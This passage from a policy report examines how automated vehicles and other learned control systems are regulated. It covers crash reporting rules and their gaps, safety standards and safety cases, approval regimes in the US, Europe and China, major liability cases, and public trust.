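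The 2025 revision, which took effect on 16 June, relaxed several of these rules. It gave companies more than the previous one day to report the worst crashes. It also stopped requiring reports of Level 2 crashes that led only to a tow, a change that Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* singles out for criticism. The revision added the $1,000 threshold and ended most duplicate reports. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) estimates that companies will spend 19,208 hours a year on reports, down from 31,319, and defends dropping minor cases on the grounds that they seldom lead to an investigation. The changes complicate research, because a fall in reported crashes after June 2025 may reflect the new thresholds rather than safer cars, and a robotaxi that brakes for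 no reason and is lightly hit from behind may no longer appear in the data.

Carmakers want to shorten the 30-second window. Their trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), proposes 5 seconds, in line with an international rule used in Europe. At 65 mph, that covers the last 145 metres before the crash. NHTSA is keeping 30 seconds to allow for the time a handover takes and for drivers who are unsure whether the system is on. The agency has the better argument, because a 5-second window would miss a crash in which the driver took control 6 seconds before impact in a situation the software had created. A long window also brings in unrelated crashes. In its comments on the order, the insurers' institute (IIHS, 2026) suggests that companies still report every crash within the window, but also state which level of automation was in use immediately before impact.

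The association wants to end Level 2 reporting altogether, arguing that the driver is responsible and that NHTSA has other sources, such as owners' complaints. It also objects to the workload, because companies have to review every crash they hear of to find the few they must report. NHTSA replies that Level 2 reports have informed many investigations.

### Crashes that nobody reports

A company has to report only the crashes it hears about. On 24 February and 3 March 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free mode, hit stationary vehicles in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people. According to NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), Ford learned of the first crash nearly two weeks later from a post on an online forum, and of the second about a month later, when investigators asked for details. Ford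 collected driving data from its cars over the mobile network, but the data did not include whether an airbag had deployed.

Tesla, whose cars send back far more data than other carmakers' cars, filed 2,439 Level 2 reports between July 2021 and December 2025, about 85 percent of the total. Nine other carmakers filed fewer than ten each. Tesla learned of 83 percent of its reported crashes from the cars' own transmissions, while the NTSB figures imply that the other carmakers together learned of roughly a quarter of theirs this way. Part of the gap in report counts must come from differences in how many owners use each system and how well it works. But more than half of the 2023 models from nine other large manufacturers could steer and control their speed at the same time, so the NTSB concluded that the database probably misses many crashes.

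This gives carmakers an incentive to collect less data, because they then have fewer crashes to report and look safer. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* proposes requiring any company that can monitor its cars to identify their crashes. The NTSB recommended that new Level 2 cars carry equipment that notifies the manufacturer of a reportable crash. Either change would probably improve the data more than another adjustment to the thresholds.

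Researchers also struggle to use the reports that do arrive. In its letter, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) says a researcher should be able to "download the latest dataset, run a program, and see usable results". "Currently, this is impossible," it writes, because duplicate records often contradict each other and many of the events are trivial. For its study of robotaxis, the institute excluded a quarter of the separate incidents because they had happened off public roads, under manual control or without any crash. It then judged 78 percent of the rest too minor to compare with crashes reported to the police, which left about 16 usable incidents in every 100.

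Even a clean list would not be enough to calculate crash rates, because companies do not have to report how far their cars drive. The insurer-funded IIHS and the carmakers' Alliance for Automotive Innovation agree that the data cannot support fair comparisons. IIHS wants monthly mileage for each location, while the Alliance takes the missing mileage as a reason to doubt the programme's value. NHTSA declines to add mileage because it uses the order as an early warning of defects and can ask for more data once it opens an investigation. That is reasonable for finding defects, but it means the public can calculate crash rates only for companies that volunteer their mileage, such as Waymo.

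### What companies may withhold

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* lets companies claim confidentiality for three items in a crash report: the version of the automation, whether the car was within its operating domain, and the written description of the crash. A properly filed claim keeps the information out of the public data until the agency's chief counsel rules on it. NHTSA treats everything else as public because police reports usually disclose it.

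These three items are among the most useful for research. Outsiders need the version to tell whether crashes became more common after an update. Without the description, a researcher may know that a car hit a cyclist but not whether the car turned across the cyclist's path or was standing still. Consumer Reports accepts that some technical details are trade secrets, but argues that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely, if ever, be confidential.

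Tesla made the companies' case for withholding these items in 2025, when *The Washington Post* sued NHTSA to get them. It argued that competitors could use them to work out how well each version of its software and hardware performs, which would harm it financially. This argument has some merit for version names, because a rival could match them with crashes and see which changes had worked. It is much weaker for whole descriptions, because Waymo's were open enough for the insurers' researchers to use, and Waymo still runs the largest driverless service in the country. IIHS recommends that NHTSA ban companies from redacting entire descriptions and give them clear guidance on smaller redactions. This would protect trade secrets while keeping the rest of each description public.

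### Why death counts differ

Published totals of deaths involving driving automation disagree mainly because each source counts a different set of crashes. The federal reports begin in mid-2021 and cover only American roads, so they leave out the deaths of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, the driver in Mountain View and the three students near Tongling. They do include deaths that the automation did not cause, such as one in San Francisco in January 2025, when a speeding car killed a man and also hit an empty Waymo.

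The federal data can also miss a death in a crash that a company did report. If an injured person dies in hospital weeks later, the company must update its report once it learns of the death, but NHTSA does not require it to find out. The data can also count one crash more than once, because several reports may describe it and the agency cannot always match them. Some totals count crashes and others count people, so Ford's two fatal BlueCruise crashes, which killed three people, could add two to one total and three to another.

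NHTSA's special crash investigations cover fewer crashes in more depth. The agency chooses which crashes to investigate, often because police or reporters suspect that automation was on. Between 2016 and December 2023, it opened more than three dozen of these investigations into Tesla crashes, which killed 23 people in total, according to Reuters. Defect investigations count crashes more narrowly still. When NHTSA closed its investigation of Autopilot in April 2024, it had identified at least 13 fatal crashes, counting only those in which foreseeable driver misuse had apparently played a part.

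Volunteer trackers such as Tesla Deaths draw on news stories, police statements and lawsuits. They can include deaths from before 2021 and from other countries, but they may list a death because a family or a driver says the system was on, before anyone has checked the car's records. They also miss crashes in which nobody mentions the automation to a reporter. The trackers are useful for finding cases, while the investigations are useful for establishing what happened in them. A death rate can't be calculated from any of these sources, because none records how far people drive with the systems on.

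### Drones and city systems

American drone operators must also report some accidents, but the requirement depends on the harm done, whatever role the software played. Under the Federal Aviation Administration's rules for small drones, the pilot must report a flight within ten days if it causes a serious injury, makes anyone lose consciousness, or does more than $500 of damage to property other than the drone. Operators must also notify the NTSB immediately if someone dies or is seriously hurt, or if a drone with an official airworthiness approval suffers substantial damage. If a perception error causes a small drone to land badly and damage only itself, there may therefore be no public record of the accident, even though researchers studying learned perception would want such cases.

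City operators have no comparable national duty to report the failures of learned controllers. Electricity companies must tell the Department of Energy about major disturbances, such as an outage that affects more than 50,000 customers for an hour or longer. Water suppliers must warn the public within 24 hours of a violation that could immediately endanger health. Both duties apply whether or not a learned controller was involved. Traffic signals have no national incident register. If collisions rose at a junction after a city installed a learned controller, a researcher would have to notice the rise in police records, then ask the city when it changed the software.

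## Standards and approval

Before a machine enters service, someone has to decide whether the evidence for its safety is good enough. Technical standards describe that evidence, and the law determines who judges it.

### What certification asks for

Classical safety engineering starts from written requirements. A requirement for cruise control might be "If the gap falls below 20 metres, command braking of at least 2 metres per second squared within 0.1 seconds". Engineers link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. They can follow these links in both directions, so they notice when a requirement has no test or when a piece of code serves no requirement.

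Engineers also work out how each part could fail and what would happen as a result. If the radar's reading froze at 60 metres, the car might run into the one in front, so they add a check that rejects frozen readings. Finally, they measure how much of the code their tests have run. For the most critical aircraft software, the standard DO-178C requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change its result on its own.

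A trained pedestrian detector does not fit this scheme. Its training examples partly replace written requirements, and engineers cannot trace any individual parameter to a purpose. A failure analysis can list "misses a pedestrian" but not the images that would cause it. Measuring how much of the code the tests run also reveals little, because a network's code consists mostly of a few loops that multiply and add. Processing one photograph runs nearly all of them, so a test set could cover all the code without containing a pedestrian.

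Better record-keeping would solve only part of this problem. The National Academies point out that monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs work only if the training data vary in all the ways that matter, and that engineers cannot check whether they do before deployment.

### Four standards for road vehicles

ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a broken chip or a programming error. Engineers rate each hazard for severity (up to 3), exposure (up to 4) and how hard it would be for people to control (up to 3). If no rating is zero, the sum gives the safety level, from A at 7 to D at 10. Suppose a fault that makes a car drift out of its lane is rated 3 for severity, 4 for exposure and 2 for control, because a driver can usually correct it. The sum is 9, or level C. In a car with no driver, the control rating rises to 3 and the same fault reaches level D.

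In ISO 26262, the limit of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour that Ranjbar and colleagues give for level D applies to random hardware failures. For software, the standard prescribes design and testing methods instead of a failure rate. A company can therefore follow the standard without establishing how often its network misses pedestrians.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. In the Tempe crash, for example, the sensors worked and the software did what Uber had designed it to do. Engineers list the conditions that could trigger such a hazard, like a low sun or a person crossing away from a crosswalk, and test the system in each. They must then show that the conditions they have not thought of are rare enough to accept. This step is the hardest because it depends largely on driving and simulating until new kinds of trouble become rare.

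ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to machine learning. It requires engineers to treat data much as they would a part of the car. For a pedestrian detector, they would state how many foggy night scenes the training data must include, check that those scenes are present and correctly labelled, keep separate data for testing, and record every later change. This partly makes up for the missing written requirement. But the document sets no minimum accuracy for a network, and a team can meet a data requirement that was badly chosen.

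UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers the whole driverless product, including its maintenance, updates and remote staff. Philip Koopman led the drafting. The standard requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It lists hazards that the argument must address and calls for an independent assessment, but it doesn't prescribe a road test or a pass mark.

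### A safety case for stopping at school buses

The top claim might be that a robotaxi passes a stopped school bus with active signals in fewer than one in 10,000 encounters, a target invented here for illustration. A company could divide the claim as follows.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The car recognises the bus and its signals in time | Detection rates on labelled recordings, by distance, light and angle | Buses or lighting missing from the recordings |
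| The planner stays stopped whatever other rules apply | Review of the rules, a proof for the planner's logic, simulation | A rule that nobody tested together with this one |
| When the car is unsure, remote staff give the right answer | Audits of past answers, tests with known scenes | Poor camera views, haste, misleading questions |
| A software update leaves all this intact | Every school-bus test repeated on each release | Tests too similar to earlier failures |
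| The company notices violations on the road | Recordings from the cars, reports from schools and police | Encounters that the car did not recognise |

Assigning numbers to the branches can reveal a problem before any driving takes place. If the car requests help in 2 percent of encounters and the staff answer wrongly once in 100 times, remote help alone causes two violations per 10,000 encounters, twice what the top claim allows. The company could then program the car to keep waiting while it detects an extended stop arm, whatever the staff tell it. This rule might have prevented the violation in Austin in January 2026.

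The sub-claim about updates is probably the weakest. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the violation rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 encounters without a violation. A fleet that meets 3,000 stopped buses a week would need ten weeks of driving on unchanged software, and the company may release a new version sooner. If it does, most of the evidence for the current version must come from simulation and older versions. An update introduced Waymo's school-bus fault in August 2025.

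Safety cases have failed badly. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger, largely because the people preparing it assumed the aircraft was safe. Because the company that wants approval also writes the safety case, the case is worth little unless somebody with access to the data tries to refute it.

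### Self-certification in the United States

American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA checks afterwards. The standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and mirrors. None yet covers how well a car drives itself, although some states, including California, require a permit for driverless service.

A carmaker whose vehicle cannot meet a standard can apply for an exemption, which covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, at first certified its own vehicle, which has no steering wheel or pedals, and NHTSA investigated. In August 2025 the agency closed the matter by granting an exemption for demonstrations, which let Zoox offer rides in Las Vegas but not charge for them. On 22 August Zoox applied for a commercial exemption from eight standards, arguing that its vehicle was at least as safe overall as one that complied.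 NHTSA later granted the commercial exemption, according to Primary Ignition's *Tesla Cybercab NHTSA Probe Escalates to Sworn Affidavit Demand* (2026).

Tesla self-certified its Cybercab, which also lacks pedals and a steering wheel, instead of applying for an exemption. It began commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an audit covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles the same day, according to its notice *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). Within two weeks the agency had ordered Tesla to answer 21 requests under oath by 30 September.

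Tesla's clearest difficulty is a brake standard that requires "a foot control", which the Cybercab lacks. NHTSA proposed in June to change this rule for driverless vehicles, but Primary Ignition considers a new version unlikely before 2028. The audit is partly about whether Tesla may treat some standards as inapplicable. Outlook Business' *No Steering Wheel, No Mirrors* reports that Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told Reuters he saw no reasonable interpretation under which the car complies.

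The wording of the brake rule supports Brooks, but the dispute has little to do with how well the vehicles drive. A Cybercab with a brake pedal would satisfy the foot-control requirement even if its software ran red lights, and a Zoox vehicle that drives very well may still need an exemption.

### Type approval in Europe and permits in China

In Europe, a national authority must approve a vehicle type, including its driver assistance, before the manufacturer may sell it. Independent technical services usually carry out the tests, and other member countries accept the result. In 2019 Tesla limited how sharply Autopilot could steer on European roads to comply with UN steering rules, and owners complained that the car could no longer take bends it had handled before. The limit reduced the risk of a sudden steering error, but drivers who had grown used to the system had to steer through more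 bends themselves. EU rules have allowed approval of fully driverless vehicles since 2022, initially for no more than 1,500 cars of a type per year.

China uses permits, so the state can attach conditions to each product. In December 2025, the industry ministry approved the first two Level 3 cars, which could drive themselves only on named roads, one in Chongqing at up to 50 km/h and the other in Beijing at up to 80 km/h. The authorities can also stop issuing permits, as they did for Level 4 cars after the stoppage in Wuhan.

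The rules for driver assistance became stricter after the Tongling crash. In April 2025 the ministry told carmakers not to advertise such systems as "autonomous driving" and tightened its control of software updates. In September it published a draft mandatory safety standard for these systems, planned to take effect in 2027. These rules affect far more people than those for robotaxis. Cars with combined driver assistance made up 70 percent of new passenger car sales in China in 2026, according to ministry figures in Zhang (2026), *UN adopts first global standard for automated driving as China expands role*.

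By June 2026, China had drafted a mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 automated driving, which was going through approval (Wang (2026), *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet*). According to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026), the ministry said it would build on new UN rules and add more detailed technical requirements.

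### The UN regulation on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum in Geneva adopted the same requirements for automated driving under two treaties. Members of the 1958 treaty, including the EU countries, Britain and Japan, recognise each other's approvals. The United States, China and Canada belong only to the 1998 treaty, which does not provide for mutual recognition (The Korea Herald, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*). Neither text covers driver assistance.

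Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes a draft under which manufacturers must submit a safety case and pass an audit of how they manage safety from development to retirement. They must also fit a data recorder, show that their simulators and track tests are credible, and report serious events once the cars are in service. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley interprets the draft as allowing authorities to demand demonstrations or further tests.

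Automated vehicles must be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver", a stricter comparison than the average driver in Waymo's crash statistics. There is no single way to measure this. In May, Britain proposed explanatory text under which manufacturers would explain how they apply the standard. They could use either a model of a reference driver or rules of good behaviour (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, 2026). The Waymo that hit a girl in Santa Monica might pass under the first method, because it braked better than the modelled driver, but fail under the second because of its speed near a school.

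The regulation under the 1958 agreement, provisionally number 185, was not yet in force in late 2026. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), UN News expected it to take effect in about a month, but under the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), countries have six months from 30 July to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, it will take effect at the end of January 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the working group still has to address software updates, which are a serious omission for learned systems, and the details of in-service monitoring.

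An American vote for the text does not make it American law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country is expected to begin its own process for adopting some or all of the text. A country that then decides it cannot do so notifies the forum in writing, with its reason.

### American plans for a driving test

NHTSA has started work on tests of how automated cars behave. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told Bloomberg in July 2026 that he wanted to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends. He said a manufacturer should be able to "know with certainty" whether its vehicle passes (*US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, Claims Journal, 2026).

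This kind of certainty is hard to combine with machine learning. If NHTSA publishes the exact test, a manufacturer can train its software on that scene, and a pass is then weaker evidence that the software can handle a bus parked at another angle. If the agency varies the scene or keeps it secret, the result is better evidence, but the manufacturer cannot know in advance whether its software will pass. One compromise is to publish the range of scenes and the required pass rate, then draw the test scenes at random.

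NHTSA is removing regulatory obstacles to automated cars. It began work on eight rules in a year, including those on brake pedals and mirrors, but the existing standards remain in force until it finishes, according to Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026). Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026) reports that in October the agency proposed changes to the lighting rules, including a standard for optional cyan lamps that mark a car as automated.

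Congress has made the most progress on driverless trucks. In May 2026 a House committee voted 62 to 2 for a transport bill that would give the government two years to write a safety standard for them (Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026)). Manufacturers would still certify themselves, but they would have to present a safety case showing that the truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver. The safety case would have to cover skills such as recognising school buses (FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework*). In November, campaigners were still petitioning Democrats to abandon the bill (Wilson's *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (2026)).

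A separate bill for cars, the SELF DRIVE Act, passed a House panel by 12 votes to 11. It would require federal standards by September 2027, according to Fox News' *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*. But Mondaq reported after the May vote that it was unclear whether the responsible committee would reach agreement.

### Britain, the EU's AI Act and aviation

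Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 lets the government authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it drives as safely as careful and competent human drivers. A company then becomes responsible for how the vehicle drives, and the person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for its driving errors. The government planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027 and to issue permits for pilot taxi and bus services before then.

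The EU's AI Act imposes duties on "high-risk" AI, including risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for most listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The earlier date applies to safety components in road traffic management and in water, gas and electricity supply, whose suppliers will normally assess their own compliance. Cars and aircraft are largely outside these duties. EU lawmakers must instead take the Act's requirements into account when they revise the vehicle and aviation rules, so the delay has little effect on robotaxis.

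Aviation has the strictest software approval and has moved most slowly on machine learning. The FAA's 2024 roadmap on AI separates networks whose parameters stay fixed in service from those that keep learning, and recommends starting with uses where an error does little harm. The European regulator, EASA, published its first proposed rules for trustworthy AI in November 2025, which focus on systems that assist or work with people rather than systems that fly autonomously.

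Drone rules depend more on the operation than on the software. In Europe, operators who want to fly a drone beyond their line of sight over a town generally have to assess the risk to people below and in the air, then apply for authorisation. In the United States, the FAA proposed in August 2025 that manufacturers of drones for such flights declare that their aircraft meet agreed industry standards, instead of going through full certification. This is closer to how carmakers certify cars than to how the FAA approves airliners. None of these rules yet includes a general method for showing that a learned perception system will find a clear place to land.

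### Approve first or recall later

Prior approval lets someone other than the manufacturer examine the evidence before the public bears the risk. This is especially important for learned systems, because thousands of cars can have the same fault on the same day. If a regulator had asked Tesla in 2021 for tests of its camera-degradation software, the regulator might have found the weakness with glare before millions of cars had it. Airliners, which need approval, are among the safest machines people use.

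But approval is unreliable when the test is inadequate. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed their official emissions tests because the software detected the test and cleaned the exhaust during it. Researchers uncovered the discrepancy by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX although a single faulty sensor could make its software push the nose down, and 346 people died in two crashes. There is even less agreement about what to test in automated driving. "There isn't agreement yet on what an appropriate performance standard is," the policy analyst Marc Scribner said in Reason's *House Transportation Bill Eliminates Obscure Rule That Effectively Bans Driverless Trucks* (2026). For that reason, he supports self-certification with a safety case.

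A recall uses evidence that no authority could have had beforehand, and a software remedy can reach a whole fleet in days. However, a recall can happen only after someone has been exposed to the fault and the regulator has heard of it. Remedies can also fall short, as Tesla's 2023 recall and Waymo's school-bus update did. Recalls are slow when the company disputes the problem. NHTSA opened its investigation of Teslas in poor visibility in October 2024 and had still not decided on a recall when it wrote to the company in July 2026.

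Approval in stages would use both the safety case and results from the road, and would work better than relying on either alone. A regulator could review the safety case, allow a small fleet, and raise the limit as results come in. At Waymo's recent mileage per car, 250 cars would drive about 3 million miles in three months. Waymo's benchmark implies that human drivers would have about 12 injury crashes over that distance. A fleet twice as dangerous would have about 24, and the regulator would probably notice. With 2,500 cars, the American exemption limit, the benchmark for the same period would be about 120 injury crashes and 7 serious ones, enough to detect much smaller differences in the injury rate. Each major update could start again with part of the fleet. This would not catch a fault that appears only in a rare flood, but it would limit how many cars have the fault when the flood comes.

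## What accidents cost, and what delay costs

If regulators allow a learned driving system on the road too early, it will injure people in crashes that better software would have avoided, but if they wait too long, people will die in crashes that the system would have prevented. Harm the system causes is easier to trace than harm from delay because it has identifiable victims and leaves a record of fines, lawsuits and company losses.

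### Uber and Cruise after their crashes

After one of its self-driving cars killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe in March 2018, Uber suspended testing in every city, and it settled with members of her family within two weeks. Arizona's governor barred the company from testing in the state, and in May Uber closed its programme there. That December it put a few cars back on the road in Pittsburgh, at low speeds and with two employees in each. Two years later it handed its self-driving unit to a competitor, Aurora, and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal. Uber lost nine months of road testing because of the crash, but the crash only partly explains the sale. The company was also losing billions of dollars a year, and the pandemic had cut demand for rides.

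The consequences for Cruise are better documented. Three weeks after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists among the grounds that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars, according to ABC7 News' *NHTSA* (2024). It also laid off about a quarter of its workforce.

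Three fines followed in 2024, all for what Cruise left out of its reports rather than for the crash itself. California's utilities commission imposed its maximum of $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days Cruise withheld information (Kachwala and Shepardson, 2024). NHTSA added a $1.5 million penalty and at least two years of closer oversight. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, describes a $500,000 criminal fine and an agreement that lets prosecutors revive the charge if Cruise breaks its terms within three years. The company also paid the injured woman $8 million (SFist, 2024).

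The fines and the settlement come to about $10.1 million. Cruise's operating loss for 2024 was $3.04 billion, according to its owner GM (2025), or about $8.3 million a day, so the company lost as much about every 29 hours. Losing its permits hurt the company far more, because it could no longer carry passengers in driverless cars in its main market but still had to pay its engineers.

GM's executives said for more than a year that Cruise's robotaxis would return (Mathews, 2024), but in December 2024 GM stopped funding them. GM (2024) blamed growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business, and did not mention the crash. Those reasons are credible. KQED's *After Losing Billions, GM Ends Effort to Develop Cruise Robotaxis* puts Cruise's operating losses since 2016 at more than $10 billion, against revenue of less than $500 million. Ford had closed its own self-driving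 venture, Argo AI, two years earlier without a comparable crash, because it expected no profit for years. But the crash also kept Cruise off the road while Waymo expanded, which made the competition worse. The crash probably brought forward a decision that the losses might have forced anyway.

### The Florida verdict

In April 2019 a driver using Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, bent down to look for a dropped phone. His Tesla went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit two people standing beside a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered severe injuries. In August 2025 a jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent responsible, according to Insurance Journal (2026). It was the first federal jury verdict on a fatal Autopilot crash.

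The jury set compensation for the victims' losses at $129 million. Tesla's share is about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of $243 million. Michigan Public (2025) reports that Tesla says a pretrial agreement limits punitive damages to three times its own share of the compensation, or $129 million, which would reduce the total to $172 million. The plaintiffs say the limit is three times the whole compensation, or $387 million, which would leave the award unchanged.

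The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The appeal was still pending in November, when *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reported Tesla's argument that the driver's recklessness, not a defect in the car, caused the crash. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to erase the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

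Business groups argue that the $243 million verdict against Tesla could stifle innovation (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that liability encourages companies to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). The sums give both sides some support. Spread over the 1.74 million active users of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, the verdict comes to about $140 each, which is unlikely to end the product. But NHTSA linked at least 13 fatal Autopilot crashes to foreseeable misuse, and 13 such verdicts would cost about $3.2 billion, or more than $1,800 per user. A bill of that size would give a company good reason to improve its driver monitoring, and perhaps also to withdraw features that help more people than they hurt.

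### Do accidents reduce trust?

In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 American adults, 71 percent said they would be "not too" or "not at all" comfortable riding in a driverless car (Pew Research Center, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*, 2026). Among people who had already ridden in one, 40 percent were extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5 percent of everyone else. Part of that gap must come from self-selection, since nervous people are less likely to take a ride.

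Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026) reports that 83 percent of riders surveyed by Cox Automotive, a car-industry services company, thought better of the cars after a ride. Among people who had never taken one, 64 percent wanted the car to be "significantly safer" than a human driver. Waymo's injury record arguably meets that standard already, so some of these people may not know about it or may not believe it.

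Cox's sample probably overrepresents people who are interested in cars. Scripps News' *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* reports that 18 percent of Cox's respondents had ridden in a robotaxi, but Pew found only 5 percent in February. For both figures to be right, about 35 million Americans would have had to take their first ride in under eight months. At 500,000 rides a week, Waymo gave roughly 16 million rides in that time, many of them to regular customers.

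The longest series of polls comes from the American Automobile Association (AAA), which asks drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle.

| AAA survey | Afraid to ride |
|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% |
| Late 2017 | 63% |
| Spring 2018, after the Tempe and Mountain View deaths | 73% |
| 2022 | 55% |
| 2023, before the Cruise crash | 68% |
| 2024, after the Cruise crash | 66% |
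| January 2025 | 61% |

Hawkins, in *Self-driving car crashes put a dent in consumer trust, poll says*, links the rise in 2018 to the crashes. The link is plausible because a 10-point change is too large to be chance in samples of about 1,000 drivers. However, fear had been higher a year before anyone died in Tempe. The sharpest rise in the table, 13 points, came before the Cruise crash, though news stories about Tesla crashes may have contributed. Fear dropped slightly after the Cruise crash, by an amount that could be chance. These polls cannot isolate the effect of the crashes because they have no comparison group that had not heard about them. They suggest that any effect fades within a few years.

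San Francisco residents now view the cars fairly favorably, even though the Cruise crash happened there. In a poll of 1,077 registered voters in the city, 42 percent called the cars "a good thing" and 18 percent reacted negatively, according to Mass Transit's *New poll shows what San Francisco residents really think about Waymo cars*. Residents see the cars every day and many have ridden in them, so familiarity may have outweighed the memory of one crash.

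### Who restricts the cars, and why

San Francisco's government wanted limits on driverless cars before the Cruise crash. In August 2023 California's utilities commission voted 3 to 1 to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides at any hour, although the city's fire chief had complained that the cars got in the way of her crews. *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (San Francisco City Attorney, 2023) notes that the city had asked the commission to set safety requirements before allowing expansion. The city had little power to set its own requirements because the state issues the permits. Austin's school district was in a similar position when Waymo refused its request to stop driving during the hours when students travel to and from school.

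Jobs matter at least as much as safety in some places. In 2025 Boston councillors proposed requiring a human safety operator in every self-driving car, with support from the Teamsters union, whose members include drivers. New York's governor withdrew a plan in February 2026 to allow robotaxis outside New York City, after it failed to get enough support in the legislature. In London, where the first services received licences in August 2026, the GMB union has asked for a fund to help taxi drivers through the transition. Auto Express' *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* describes a YouGov poll in which 73 percent of British respondents said they would be uncomfortable riding in a self-driving car. Job losses worried them more than safety did.

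American opinion is similar. In a study of 4,631 adults, about 85 percent expected driverless cars to eliminate jobs, and 62 percent said they would probably or definitely not want to ride in one, according to KPBS's *UCSD study reveals public remains skeptical about driverless vehicles on safety* (2026). Better crash statistics would not address concerns about job losses or complaints about traffic, which robotaxis add to whenever they drive around empty.

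Insurers can also restrict the cars by refusing cover or making it expensive, though a large company may be able to insure itself. Texas, for example, accepts either liability insurance or self-insurance from companies that operate driverless vehicles, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Poll*. So far, some insurers have lowered their prices instead. In January 2026 the American insurer Lemonade offered Tesla owners about half the usual rate for each mile driven with Full Self-Driving on.

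### Is safety what holds adoption back?

Waymo's ridership has grown despite bad safety news, which suggests that fear of accidents is not the main limit on use. Its paid rides grew tenfold between May 2024 and March 2026, a period that included the school-bus violations, the San Francisco blackout and the collision with a child in Santa Monica. Its California rides reached a record in September 2026, after the recalls over flooding and construction zones. Customers were also willing to pay extra. In the spring of 2025, the price-comparison company Obi found that a Waymo ride in San Francisco cost $20.43 on average, compared with $15.58 for an Uber.

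Few Americans have ridden in a driverless car, mainly because most live where they can't order one. How quickly that changes depends on how many cars companies can afford, which cities and states permit them, and whether the companies can survive their early losses. Cruise's costs were more than $3 billion a year, which fares from one city would not have covered even if everyone there had been willing to ride.

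Safety still affects adoption through regulators. California stopped Cruise's service because of a crash and a misleading account of it, and passengers had little say. A company's most urgent safety task may therefore be to convince a few officials, who can ask for much better evidence than most passengers see. Private cars may be different, because each buyer has to trust the system enough to pay for it.

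### The cost of waiting

The World Health Organization estimates that 1.19 million people died on the world's roads in 2021, or about 3,300 a day. In the United States, the 2025 death rate over roughly 3.3 trillion miles of driving works out to about 36,000 deaths a year, or 100 a day. If automated cars could prevent most of these deaths, each year of delay in adopting them would mean many avoidable deaths.

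RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) quantifies this argument. RAND researchers Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared early and late introduction of the vehicles across 500 scenarios for the United States, and the article describes two of them.

| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| First sales | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at first sale, compared with human drivers | 10% safer | Nearly perfect |
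| Later safety | About 90% safer by 2035 | Nearly perfect throughout |
| Time to reach 80% of miles driven | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

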